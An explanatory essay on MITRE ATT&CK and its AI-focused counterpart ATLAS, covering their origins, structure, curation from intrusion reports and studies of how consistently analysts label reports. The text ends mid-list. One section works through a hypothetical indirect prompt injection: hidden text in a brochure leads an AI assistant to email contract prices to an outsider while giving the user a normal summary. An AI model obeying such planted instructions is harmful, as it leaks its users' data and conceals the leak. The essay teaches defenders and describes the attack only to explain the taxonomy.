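# MITRE ATT&amp;CK as a shared language for security, and whether MITRE ATLAS can repeat its success

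## What ATT&CK and ATLAS are and how to read them

MITRE ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge) is a public catalogue of what intruders do when they break into computer networks. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains the catalogue, which grew out of an experiment MITRE ran at Fort Meade, Maryland. MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a newer catalogue in the same format, begun in 2020 under another name. It lists attacks on AI systems, such as copying a model by querying it repeatedly, corrupting its training data, or slipping a chatbot instructions that its owner never gave.

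Both catalogues are free to use. Each entry has a name, a description and a number, which lets readers match accounts that use different words for the same behaviour. One firm's report on a break-in may mention "malicious scripts", another "fileless malware", and a security alert "suspicious PowerShell". Readers can't quickly tell whether these mean the same thing unless all three carry the same label, such as T1059.001. MITRE (2026) calls ATT&CK "a common language for threat-informed defense". *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), a collection of reports labelled by hand, uses ATT&CK because different reports describe the same behaviour differently, which makes them hard to compare.

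### Tactics, techniques and procedures

A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting in (Initial Access), running code (Execution), surviving a restart (Persistence) or carrying data out (Exfiltration). A technique is a general way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a narrower variant of it. Phishing is technique T1566, and phishing with an attached file is T1566.001, where the digits after the dot mark the sub-technique. Below both is the procedure, the exact way one attacker did it in one case, including the specific file, command and server used.

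The matrix is a table with tactics as column headings and the techniques for each tactic listed underneath. The columns run from left to right in the rough order of an attack, though real intruders skip some and return to others. A technique can appear in several columns because it can serve more than one tactic (*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, 2026). ATT&CK has separate matrices for three domains: Enterprise (which includes ordinary computers and cloud services), Mobile, and ICS (the industrial control systems that run power plants and waterworks).

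### A break-in described in ATT&CK

Suppose an accountant gets an email with an overdue invoice attached as a Word document. The accountant opens it and clicks through the warning. The document starts PowerShell, the scripting tool built into Windows, and PowerShell downloads a remote-control program from the attacker's server. It then adds the program to the list of things Windows starts whenever the user logs in, so the next morning, after a restart, the attacker still has the machine. In ATT&CK the story comes out like this:

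| What happened | Technique | Identifier | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice arrives by email | Phishing: Spearphishing Attachment | T1566.001 | Initial Access |
| The accountant opens it | User Execution: Malicious File | T1204.002 | Execution |
| PowerShell runs the attacker's commands | Command and Scripting Interpreter: PowerShell | T1059.001 | Execution |
| PowerShell downloads the program | Ingress Tool Transfer | T1105 | Command and Control |
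| Windows starts the program at every login | Boot or Logon Autostart Execution: Registry Run Keys / Startup Folder | T1547.001 | Persistence |

The five numbers leave out the invoice, the program's name and the server's address, because those details belong to the procedure. An attack that used the same techniques with a different lure and different malware would get the same numbers. Leaving out this detail also makes the labels useful to defenders, because an attacker can change a server address in minutes but needs more effort to find a new way for malware to survive a restart.

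Labelling a report, rule, product or test in this way is called mapping. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* first picks the tactic for each behaviour, then the most specific technique that the report supports. If a report on the accountant's case said only that "a script" ran, the behaviour would be mapped to the parent technique, T1059, because PowerShell would be a guess. The paper describes this as the hardest part of the work, since it meant weighing each behaviour against 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques.

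A mapping also needs a version number, because MITRE adds, retires and replaces entries. For the same reason, *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), a study of automatic labelling, converts every identifier to a single version before using it. MITRE can also change whole columns. The April release, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), split the Enterprise tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, so an older report that files a step under Defense Evasion refers to a column that the Enterprise matrix no longer has.

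People use the five numbers differently depending on their job. Threat intelligence analysts, who collect and study information about attackers, attach them to reports to see which techniques recur. Detection engineers write the rules that raise an alert when recorded activity matches a pattern. One talk at *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, MITRE's conference for ATT&CK users, drew on work by the intelligence firm Recorded Future to show both jobs in sequence, first extracting techniques from published reports and then writing rules for them in Sigma, a common rule format.

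Red teams, who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, can run an ATT&CK technique as a test. The security company Red Canary (2026) gives an example in the newsletter for Atomic Red Team, a free library of such tests. Nedheesh Hasija, an analyst in India, set up a home lab with the Windows logging tool Sysmon and practised detecting malicious PowerShell. The command that launched the test, Invoke-AtomicTest T1059.001, identifies the technique by its ATT&CK number. A company shopping for security software can use the numbers more simply, by giving several vendors the same list and asking which techniques each product would catch. The paper that explains the catalogue's design, *MITRE ATT&CK* by Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, also lists security engineers, risk managers and threat hunters as users.

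The buyer is asking about coverage, the share of techniques for which a product or team has at least one detection. If the accountant's employer has a rule for PowerShell and a rule for the login entry, it covers two of the five techniques, or 40%. That may be enough, since one alert can be enough to stop the intruder. But it may also be worth very little, because a rule that looks for a single well-known PowerShell command counts as coverage of T1059.001, and the attacker can type a different command. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* also reports that existing rules cover only a fraction of the techniques in the matrix. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), a research programme that MITRE runs with member companies, has moved on from the simple count. Its *Blog Posts* offer a way to measure the quality of detections "beyond an ATT&CK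 heatmap", which is a picture of the matrix with the covered cells coloured in.

### A leak described in ATLAS

Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because many systems feed instructions and data to the model together. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *artificial intelligence prompt injection* explains that, as a result, the model may mistake an attacker's text for a trusted instruction.

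Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can search their mail and files and send messages. An outsider emails the sales department a brochure that contains instructions in white text on a white background, directing any AI that reads it to find the current contract prices and send them to a certain address. Two weeks later, an employee asks the assistant to summarise the brochure. The assistant reads the hidden instructions along with the rest, emails the prices to that address, and gives the employee a good summary.

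| What happened | Technique | Identifier | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider writes and tries out the hidden text | LLM Prompt Crafting | AML.T0065 | Resource Development |
| The brochure lands in a mailbox | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | AML.T0093 | Initial Access, Persistence |
| The assistant reads the text and obeys it | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | AML.T0051.001 | Execution |
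| The assistant looks up the prices | Data from AI Services | AML.T0085 | Collection |
| The assistant emails them out | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | AML.T0086 | Exfiltration |

The identifiers and tactics come from the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) data file. Anyone who can read ATT&CK can read the table in the same way. The second row has two tactics because the planted text both gets the attacker in and keeps the attack going. MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* entry warns that such text may stay in a system for a long time and affect several users and AI tools. The fourth row stops at the parent technique because the story leaves open whether the assistant found the prices in a search index or through one of its tools, and ATLAS has a sub-technique for each.

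"Indirect" in the third row means the prompt came through another source that the model reads, here a brochure. In a direct injection, the attacker types the prompt into the chat. A third variant is called "triggered", and *SoK* (2026), an October survey of prompt injection methods, still lists all three under AML.T0051. If the attacker had been chatting with the assistant and read the prices in its answer, the last row would be LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) instead.

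Parts of this story fit ATLAS awkwardly. The Execution tactic covers running malicious code, but no malicious code runs here. The assistant does what its makers built it to do, but on the wrong person's orders. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* entry describes injection as a possible way to gain initial access, yet the July file lists the technique only under Execution. The definitions don't settle where the technique belongs, so an analyst has to learn where MITRE put it.

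Fourteen of the sixteen ATLAS tactics refer to a tactic in ATT&CK. The two new ones are AI Model Access, which covers reaching the model through a public interface or obtaining its internals, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a copy of the target model to practise on. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a security training company, says these two matter most for defending AI. The brochure attack suggests otherwise, because every tactic in the table comes from ATT&CK and its new elements are techniques. One could add a row for the outsider's indirect access to the model, but the attack makes sense without it.

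ATLAS is no longer alone in covering attacks that involve AI. The October release of ATT&CK added prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents, according to the Japanese trade-press report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026).

### How big they are

MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) gives the official figures for ATT&CK v20, released on 13 October 2026. The latest ATLAS release for which a full count can be pieced together is 2026.05, dated 27 May 2026. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived capture of the data file, lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques, and CyberDefenders puts the total with sub-techniques at about 170.

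| Catalogue | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK v20, Enterprise | 15 | 227 | 479 |
| ATT&CK v20, Mobile | 12 | 78 | 47 |
| ATT&CK v20, ICS | 12 | 78 | 26 |
| ATLAS 2026.05 | 16 | 101 | about 69 |

The July release of ATLAS, 2026.07, has the same 16 tactics and last-modified date as the May release, so the May totals probably still hold. They may change soon, because ATLAS has switched to monthly releases, as *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports. Quoted technique totals can also include sub-techniques, as does the "170 techniques" given by EC-Council, a training and certification body.

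ATLAS already has more techniques than ATT&CK's mobile or industrial matrix, but it has less supporting material. ATT&CK v20 links its techniques to 182 named attacker groups, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns. ATLAS has 57 case studies, each of which describes one attack step by step, and researchers carried out some of those attacks.

### Three tests of a vocabulary

Whether ATLAS can do for AI what ATT&CK did for networks depends on what one thinks ATT&CK did. Strom and colleagues, who built it, attribute its reception to its grounding in evidence about real threats and to its use in adversary emulation (reproducing a known attacker's behaviour as a test) and in measuring defensive coverage. They are not neutral, but their account gives three things to check. The first is uptake, or who uses the vocabulary, especially among people with no tie to MITRE. The second is grounding, or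 how far the entries rest on observed attacks. The third is influence on testing, or whether anyone tests or builds a system differently because the catalogue exists.

Uptake is the easiest to see and to overrate, because a vendor can print a technique number beside every alert without changing what the product detects. Interest can also be mistaken for use. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) argues that teams without a shared vocabulary overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise, and it recommends ATLAS to help with this. But it rates ATLAS "Assess", its label for things worth a look, which is well short of telling clients to adopt it.

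MITRE bases ATT&CK on real-world observations. ATLAS also draws on "realistic demonstrations" by AI red teams and security groups, according to its own description, as copied in Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS*. Since September 2025, each ATLAS technique has carried a maturity label that shows which kind of evidence supports it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if a red team or similar exercise has made it work on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of ATLAS, listed indirect prompt injection as "demonstrated" in May 2026.

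A catalogue could have an incident behind every entry and still go unused if security teams preferred another list. It could also shape testing even if few of its entries came from real incidents. A red team can build a good exercise from a technique that only academics have tried, and with AI systems there is a case for doing so, because it may reveal a weakness before an attacker exploits it. The risk is that defenders then spend their time on techniques that interest researchers while attackers use more ordinary ones. Cunningham and Dotter describe early emulation scenarios for prompt injection against company chatbots, with code that MITRE planned to release publicly. This shows that MITRE supplies tests, but it would have influence only if other people ran them and changed their chatbots afterwards.

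## The Fort Meade experiment and the first ATT&CK matrix

MITRE started the Fort Meade Experiment (FMX) in 2010 to find intruders who had already got past a network's defences. Companies then relied mainly on antivirus software and on sensors at the edge of the network, and an intruder who got past both could stay for months. In Vamosi's podcast *The Hacker Mind* (2021), Frank Duff, one of the defenders in the experiment, said intruders typically stayed about 210 days. The FMX researchers therefore assumed an intruder was already inside and looked for signs of one on the computers themselves.

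*Finding Cyber Threats with ATT&CK-Based Analytics* (Strom, Battaglia and colleagues, 2017) describes a live network of about 250 PCs that MITRE employees used for their daily work. Duff's team added sensors to the PCs. It built the sensors itself because endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which record activity on computers and flag attacks, were not yet available. The sensors recorded which programs started and the full commands that started them. A laboratory would have been easier to control, but a detection rule that works there can fail in an office, where administrators run many of the same commands as intruders.

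### Six games

MITRE ran six "cyber games" on this network in 2012 and 2013. A red team played the intruder, a blue team played the defenders, and a white team planned the attack and refereed. The blue team usually began its search several weeks after the attack, knowing only that something had happened within a period of about a month. Real defenders often start from a similar position.

In the first game the blue team had no background in this kind of work, yet it found much of what the red team had done, helped by the red team being deliberately noisy and leaving marker files on the computers it reached. In the second game the red team renamed the built-in Windows commands it used, and the blue team had its worst result of the series. In the third, the white team steered the red team towards a mix of behaviour that existing rules should catch and behaviour the blue team hadn't met. The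 blue team found most of it, but struggled to work out what data had left the network and how the red team had kept its access after restarts.

One detection rule went through three versions. The first was a list of Windows commands that intruders were known to use, and in the first game it raised far too many alerts. The team rewrote it to look for several such commands run together, but then the red team renamed its tools and the rule missed them. The defenders then searched for the arguments, the options typed after a command, which stay the same when someone renames the program. This produced more false alarms, but it found the red team.

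Blake Strom, who led the work on the catalogue, later wrote in *ATT&CK 101* (2018) that the exercises brought "a rapid improvement in detection capability". The 2017 report describes the results of the games in words, without detection rates, and the blue team did about as well in the third game as in the first. The white team changed the difficulty each time, so similar results could hide real progress. The history of the one rule is better evidence of improvement, because it shows which failure led to which repair.

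### The spreadsheet

The white team, which was observing, also noticed that the red team wasn't behaving like real attackers. When the observers asked it to change, they lacked a shared vocabulary to explain what they wanted. Adam Pennington, who now leads ATT&CK, describes this problem in Help Net Security's anniversary interview, *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital*. In a short history on MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense* page, he credits Strom with seeing that the red and blue teams had no way to talk to each other.

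Published reports on intrusions were little help with this. A report might mention "lateral movement", meaning that the intruder moved from one computer to another, without saying how. But an intruder can do that by logging in through Windows remote desktop, or by copying a program to a shared folder and running it remotely. A red team has to know which method to imitate, and a blue team has to know which traces to look for.

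According to Pennington, the white team took its scenarios from honeypots, decoy systems that record what real intruders do. MITRE had experience of this, as it once discovered an advanced intruder in its own network and built an environment where staff could watch the intruder at work (MITRE, 2020). Some of the honeypot data may have come from that episode, since Pennington has spent years on this kind of deception and, according to MITRE's *ATT&CK Advisory Council Members & Bios*, collected much of the intelligence behind the first techniques.

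The exercise ended with an Excel spreadsheet of intrusion techniques. Duff remembers it as a list of what the red team was doing, while Pennington remembers it as a list of behaviour seen from real attackers. Both could be right if the red team was by then copying real attackers. The design paper by Strom and colleagues is closer to Pennington's version. In that account, the researchers sorted the observed behaviour of real groups into categories, then used the result to plan exercises.

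The paper dates the first ATT&CK model to September 2013. The red team used it to plan attacks, and the blue team used it to track which behaviour they could detect. Duff's team also found it useful as a scorecard for managers, who wanted to know why they were paying for a red team every other month.

MITRE published the catalogue as a wiki in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. At first hardly anyone responded. Because the matrix grew out of the FMX exercises, it covered only Windows and only what an intruder does after getting in. It had no column for the phishing email in the accountant's story.

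### Between the kill chain and the malware list

Security teams already had ways to describe an attack. In 2011, Lockheed Martin had published its "kill chain", which divides an attack into stages. MITRE used a similar model, and its *Detecting the Adversary Post-Compromise with Threat Models and Behavioral Analytics* (2016) lists the seven stages as Recon, Weaponize, Deliver, Exploit, Control, Execute and Maintain. Strom found such models "too high-level to relate behaviors to defenses". Databases of malware and software vulnerabilities are exact, but they give little idea of how an attacker uses the items in them. The design paper places ATT&CK between these models and the databases.

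An example in the 2017 report shows the difference. An intruder who controls one PC uses schtasks.exe, the Windows tool for scheduling jobs, to make a second PC run a file at a set time. This requires administrator rights on the second PC and a way to copy the file there.

| Level | Description of the behaviour | What a defender can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stage model | Execute | Judge how far the attack has got and decide whether that stage needs more defences |
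| ATT&CK | Scheduled Task (T1053) | Record the traces of remote scheduling and write a rule for them |
| Malware database | The digital fingerprint of the file that ran | Block that file and search other computers for it |

The defender can't tell from the stage model which records to collect, but can from the fingerprint. A match is strong evidence of an attack, but the attacker can change the fingerprint by altering the file. A vulnerability database would have no entry, because schtasks.exe is working as Microsoft intended.

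At the ATT&CK level, the defender can look for the scheduling tool starting on the first PC, a connection opening to the second, a new entry in the second PC's task folder, and the file then running. These traces appear whatever the file contains. But administrators also schedule jobs on other people's computers, so a rule for T1053 will raise false alarms unless it also checks for related events before and after, such as a password theft or an unknown program opening a network connection.

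MITRE kept the kill chain's stage model and added detail to the part of an attack that FMX studied. Strom and colleagues present the ten tactics that ATT&CK had by 2017 as an expansion of the model's last three stages, Control, Execute and Maintain.

The design paper also describes ATT&CK as taking the attacker's point of view. An ATT&CK entry starts with what the attacker does and why, whereas many security models start with what the defender wants to protect or how severe a software flaw is. This helps an analyst who has only a single alert about a scheduled task. The attacker must have obtained administrator rights somehow and probably wanted the task to do something next, so the analyst can look for both.

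### What earns an entry

The third design principle is that entries should rest on real use, and public reports of intrusions supply most of the evidence. The rule is looser than it sounds. Strom and colleagues distinguish four grades of evidence:

- public reports describe attackers using the technique
- only private reports describe its use, though the technique itself is publicly known
- attackers probably use it, but reports are scarce
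- no report of any kind shows attackers using it

Even a technique in the last group can be included if red teams have published it and MITRE judges that attackers are likely to use it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* still allows for such research, on the grounds that attackers often adopt new methods quickly. There is a good case for this, since most victims never publish what happened to them. MITRE also accepted a wider range of evidence for Linux and Mac computers, where it had fewer reports of the persistent groups it was tracking. ATT&CK has therefore always contained some techniques without a known incident behind them, so ATLAS's acceptance of researchers' demonstrations is a difference of degree.

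Once a behaviour qualifies, MITRE has to decide whether it should be a new technique, a sub-technique of an existing one, or only added detail in an existing entry. The paper's main tests are whether attackers carry it out differently from similar techniques, whether it takes different data to detect or a different measure to prevent, and whether red teams and defenders would think of it as separate.

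The paper classifies its two worked examples differently. In process injection, an attacker loads malicious code into a legitimate program that is already running. Many groups do it, and to detect it well a defender has to watch running programs in real time. Related methods start a new program instead, which gives defenders other chances to notice. Process injection therefore gets its own technique, with variants listed under it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a badly written web form. There are many ways to phrase the commands, but defenders detect and prevent them in much the same way, and the attacker's aim is usually to break in through a public website. The paper therefore treats SQL injection as a detail of the technique Exploit Public-Facing Application.

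These tests leave room for judgement, and the paper calls the process "as much of an art as it is a science". PowerShell, for example, is one of several scripting tools and could have stayed in a general entry on scripting. In the 2018 edition of the paper, Strom and colleagues explain that they made it a separate technique because so many groups used it and because it had its own logs and defences. Two years later MITRE moved it back under a broader heading.

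### How the matrix grew

From 2016, MITRE also tracked named attacker groups and their software. In 2017 it extended the main matrix to macOS and Linux, published a separate matrix for mobile devices, and added PRE-ATT&CK, a companion model of what attackers do before they break in. It added cloud services in 2019 and industrial control systems in 2020.

Some changes corrected assumptions left over from the exercises. The 2015 matrix put gathering files and removing them from the network under one tactic, Exfiltration. MITRE later split off Collection, because the two can happen at different times and defenders can detect them in different places. MITRE had also assumed that attackers came to steal information, so the matrix had no tactic for destroying it or locking it up. In 2019, after a run of ransomware and disk-wiping attacks, MITRE added the Impact tactic.

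By then the list had grown to 266 techniques, some very broad and others describing a single trick, which made coverage hard to picture. MITRE introduced sub-techniques to fix this. The July 2020 release had 156 techniques and 272 sub-techniques (MITRE, 2020). Each sub-technique has only one parent, which keeps the structure simple, though some would fit under two.

The change made work for anyone who had already labelled reports or rules, because some IDs changed. PowerShell, for example, went from T1086 to T1059.001. MITRE had released a trial version in March and kept it separate from the official one for about three months so that users could comment and plan the move.

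### What the setting contributed

Until May 2015, ATT&CK was an internal tool, and the people who built it worked beside the people who used it. The red team had to be able to carry out each technique, and the blue team had to be able to look for it. These needs probably determined the level of detail more than any theory did. An entry called "Execute" would have been no use to either team, and a list of file fingerprints would have gone out of date between games.

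Sensors on the PCs kept a history of commands, so the blue team could go back weeks later and compare what it had found with what the red team had done. When it had missed something, it could check whether it lacked the data or only a rule to detect it. If the sensors had been only at the edge of the network, many of the techniques would have left no record to examine.

Almost all of this account comes from people who worked on ATT&CK, some of them speaking years later, and nobody ran the same exercises without a catalogue for comparison. Still, the early games show fairly clearly that a catalogue was needed. The red team had years of experience and the blue team had working sensors, but the white team couldn't get them to practise against realistic attacks until it had examples to copy and names for the techniques in them.

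Those examples existed because intruders had been attacking Windows networks for years and tended to repeat their methods. Strom and colleagues accept in the design paper that other fields may not have this advantage. They describe two kinds of catalogue that can follow ATT&CK's method without being an ATT&CK model, and consider both legitimate and potentially useful. One covers a field with little or no information about real attackers, such as building control systems, and so relies on theory or red-team work. The other covers a subject outside computer networks, as AMITT does for misinformation methods. ATLAS partly fits the first description.

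## How an intrusion report becomes an ATT&CK entry

The people who wrote the catalogue at Fort Meade could watch the attacks it described. Most of what MITRE has added since comes from reports that other organisations chose to publish. Someone at MITRE, often with help from an outside contributor, reads a report and picks out what the intruders did. They then match each action to a technique and link that technique, with a citation, to a group, a piece of software or a campaign.

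### One report, eighteen techniques

In February 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, the security company Volexity noticed unusual activity on the network of a customer that worked on Ukraine-related projects. The intruders were thousands of miles away but had got in through the office Wi-Fi, according to CyberInsider's *Russian Hackers APT28 Breached U.S. Company Using Nearby WiFi*. They had broken into organisations close to the target, looked for a computer with both a wired and a wireless connection, and used it to log in to the target's Wi-Fi with stolen passwords. Volexity's investigation took a month and a half, according to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'*. The company published its account, *The Nearest Neighbor Attack* (Koessel, Adair and Lancaster, 2024), on 22 November 2024.

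Three months later MITRE had drafted an entry for the campaign, which it numbered C0051. MITRE ATT&CK's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign* (2025) divides the story into 18 techniques and sub-techniques. Each has a sentence or so on what the intruders did and a citation, always to the Volexity report. Six of them show the kind of choices involved:

| What the intruders did | Technique | Identifier |
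|---|---|---|
| Tried passwords on public-facing services to find ones that worked | Brute Force: Password Spraying | T1110.003 |
| Broke into organisations near the target | Compromise Infrastructure | T1584 |
| Looked for wireless connections within range of a computer they controlled | System Network Configuration Discovery: Wi-Fi Discovery | T1016.002 |
| Joined the target's Wi-Fi | Wi-Fi Networks | T1669 |
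| Compressed the data they had collected, using PowerShell | Archive Collected Data: Archive via Utility | T1560.001 |
| Overwrote deleted files with the Windows tool cipher.exe | Disk Wipe: Disk Content Wipe | T1561.001 |

MITRE created T1669 on the same day as the campaign entry, and MITRE ATT&CK's *Wi-Fi Networks* (2025) credits two outside contributors, Cian Heasley and Menachem Goldstein. So a report can lead to a new technique in the catalogue as well as more examples of existing techniques.

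The cipher.exe row was a judgement call. MITRE filed the overwriting of already deleted files under Disk Wipe, in the Impact column, alongside attacks meant to put computers out of action. Because overwriting these files is also a good way to hide evidence, another analyst could reasonably have chosen File Deletion, a sub-technique for removing traces.

The list of 18 techniques also omits two that ATT&CK already defines, exploiting flaws and using valid accounts. According to MITRE's summary of the campaign, the intruders did both when they exploited a previously unknown Windows flaw and used stolen credentials to get onto the Wi-Fi.

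MITRE then links the campaign to a group it calls APT28, which Volexity calls GruesomeLarch and other firms call Fancy Bear or Forest Blizzard. The link adds the campaign's evidence to the group's profile. In ATT&CK's data for APT28, the sub-technique for compressing files now has an older sentence about WinRAR, sourced to a government advisory, followed by the new one about PowerShell, sourced to Volexity.

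Mistakes can also spread through ATT&CK entries. MITRE gives the campaign's last activity as November 2024, the month Volexity published its report. This looks like an error, because the intrusion Volexity investigated took place in 2022. A reader who trusted the date would think the operation had lasted almost three years.

### A campaign without a group

On 29 December 2025, attackers used data-wiping malware against Polish energy companies. The targets included more than 30 wind and solar farms, a heat and power plant, and a manufacturer. *Campaigns*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's log of changes to ATT&CK, reports that the farms lost contact with the grid operator, but electricity and heat kept flowing. The curators had a more convenient source in this case because the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, included its own ATT&CK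 tables.

Investigators disagreed about who was responsible. MITRE ATT&CK's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026) records that some reports point to Dragonfly, a group in Russia's domestic security service, and others to Sandworm, in its military intelligence. The security firm ESET favoured Sandworm with "medium confidence", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiper Attack on Polish Power Grid Linked to Russia's Sandworm*. MITRE described both views and linked the campaign to neither group. It could do this because it added campaigns to the catalogue in October 2022, and MITRE ATT&CK's *Campaigns* page allows for unattributed activity.

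The curators also linked techniques to the two wipers. DynoWiper skips certain Windows folders as it works, which MITRE ATT&CK lists as Selective Exclusion (T1679). MITRE ATT&CK links LazyWiper to Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007) on the belief that a language model wrote it, because its code contains nonsensical comments. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on thinner evidence and appears in the same list as behaviour that analysts could read directly from the code.

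### What the links show

*From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) is the largest outside check of this evidence. It compares ATT&CK v15.1 with Malpedia, a free library of malware and threat reports run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE.

| | ATT&CK v15.1 (April 2024) | Malpedia (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker groups | 152 | 800 |
| Pieces of software | 794 | 3,367 |
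| Addresses of reports | 930 | 15,699 |
| Web domains those reports come from | 218 | 2,002 |
| Techniques and sub-techniques | 839 | none |

Malpedia has about 17 times as many reports as ATT&CK, though a little of that difference comes from its ten extra months. Malpedia's page for APT28 gives the Volexity report one line in a long list, with its date, authors and title, which takes far less effort than finding 18 techniques in it, as ATT&CK did. Only 522 of ATT&CK's 930 report addresses also appear in Malpedia, so ATT&CK is not simply a smaller copy of it.

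Saha and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise partly because MITRE accepts contributions only from selected organisations. The credits for the October 2026 release suggest a more open process, since half of the twelve contributors MITRE thanks have no employer beside their names. But MITRE still decides what goes in, and its staff have limited time to read.

In the audit, 388 of the 839 techniques (46.3%) had no link to any group. (The paper's introduction gives 46.3% as the share with a link, but by the counts it is the share without one.) Saha and colleagues consider this a worrying gap in coverage, since MITRE presumably added the techniques after seeing attackers use them.

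Some of those 388 techniques may still have been observed in attacks, because a count of links to groups misses attacks that have no group. In the Polish campaign, the intruders changed the passwords on devices that connect industrial equipment to the network, to slow down the recovery, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks (C0063)*, the data file for the campaign's industrial techniques. That attack was observed and has a published source, but the campaign has no group, so the count would miss it. It would also miss malware without a known owner, such as the Conficker worm.

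The audit also counts a parent technique and its sub-techniques separately, so a parent can look unused even when attackers often use its sub-techniques. For example, it lists Input Capture as used only by APT39, although many groups use one of its sub-techniques, recording victims' keystrokes.

The 202 mobile and industrial techniques, for which MITRE tracks few groups, account for another part of the total. Even if none of them had a group, at least 186 of the 637 Enterprise techniques, or 29%, would still lack one. MITRE may have accepted some of these based on private reports or red-team research, as its rules allow. The audit's counts don't separate them from techniques with public evidence but no attribution.

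### Poor fingerprints

Saha and colleagues also looked for techniques that could identify an attacker. Only 52 of the 152 groups, or 34%, had a technique that no other group had. The share is this low because many groups use the same techniques. All five techniques in the accountant's break-in are among the ten that ATT&CK links to the most groups, and 79 groups, more than half, get victims to open a malicious file. A defender who found all five would have learned almost nothing about who was responsible.

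When many groups use the same technique, attribution is harder but detection is easier, because one good rule can catch dozens of them. Attackers are easier to identify by their software. In ATT&CK, 111 groups (73%) had malware of their own, but in Malpedia, which covers many more groups, only 24% did.

Some of this uniqueness will disappear as more reports come in. ATT&CK linked Network Denial of Service to APT28 alone, but flooding a network with traffic is such a common attack that other groups have almost certainly done it. Malware can also stop being unique to one group. Researchers thought only a group called menuPass used the UPPERCUT backdoor until another group, MirrorFace, used it in a campaign that ATT&CK lists as Operation AkaiRyū. ESET's *Operation AkaiRyū* describes the target, a diplomatic institute in Central Europe.

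A combination of techniques might still identify a group, since most pairs of groups have few techniques in common. But half the groups have 14 or fewer techniques on record, so the overlap could be small only because their profiles are incomplete.

There is some evidence that the curators miss techniques even in reports they have read. Saha and colleagues searched the 920 reports they could download from ATT&CK's references for technique identifiers. Only 122 contained any, but those mentioned 470 different techniques, more than the 451 in all of ATT&CK's group profiles combined. Some of the extra identifiers may be out of date or appear in a report for reasons unrelated to the group. Still, the gaps in the Nearest Neighbor entry suggest that omissions are real.

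### Would another analyst choose the same labels?

If two trained analysts label the same report differently, part of what ATT&CK records about a group depends on who read the report. Researchers usually test this with Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce.

Suppose two analysts read the same 100 sentences and mark the ones that describe PowerShell. Both mark the same 10, and each marks 5 more that the other leaves out. They agree on 90 sentences, but 80 of those are ones that neither marked.

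But each analyst marked only 15 sentences. If they had picked those at random, both would have marked a given sentence 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15) and both would have skipped it 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85). They would therefore have agreed on 74.5% of the sentences by luck. Kappa takes this into account:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

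A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. By convention, researchers call scores from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

Four recent studies measured agreement on ATT&CK labels: *CTI-HAL* (Della Penna, Natella and colleagues, 2025), *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026), *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), and *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities*.

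| Study | What the annotators did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Della Penna and colleagues | Two people found and labelled passages in reports on one group, APT29 | 0.70 (Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure) |
| Ryan and colleagues | Two people labelled sentences from 83 reports, choosing from 211 techniques, and cross-checked samples | 0.68 on average, after relabelling |
| Cheng and colleagues | Three trained annotators labelled 150 reports, two to a report, using only parent techniques | 0.76 |
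| *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* | Two researchers judged whether 147 existing labels were right | 0.67 (weighted, so that near misses count less) |

The scores are close, but judging an existing label is easier than choosing one from a list of hundreds. The two researchers who judged existing labels gave the same verdict on 132 of the 147, or 90%. Their kappa is much lower because each of them approved 119 labels, so they would have agreed on about two-thirds by chance. After discussing the results, they changed or dropped 34 labels, nearly a quarter, so their agreement with each other didn't mean the original labelling was sound.

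Cheng and colleagues got the highest score under favourable conditions. Their annotators had relevant qualifications or publications, passed a labelling test, and worked from a 20-page guide. They also ignored sub-techniques, so nobody had to decide between two kinds of phishing. They still disagreed, mostly over three kinds of sentence:

- A sentence describes two actions, such as stealing a password and then using it to reach another computer, and the annotators differ on which is the main one.
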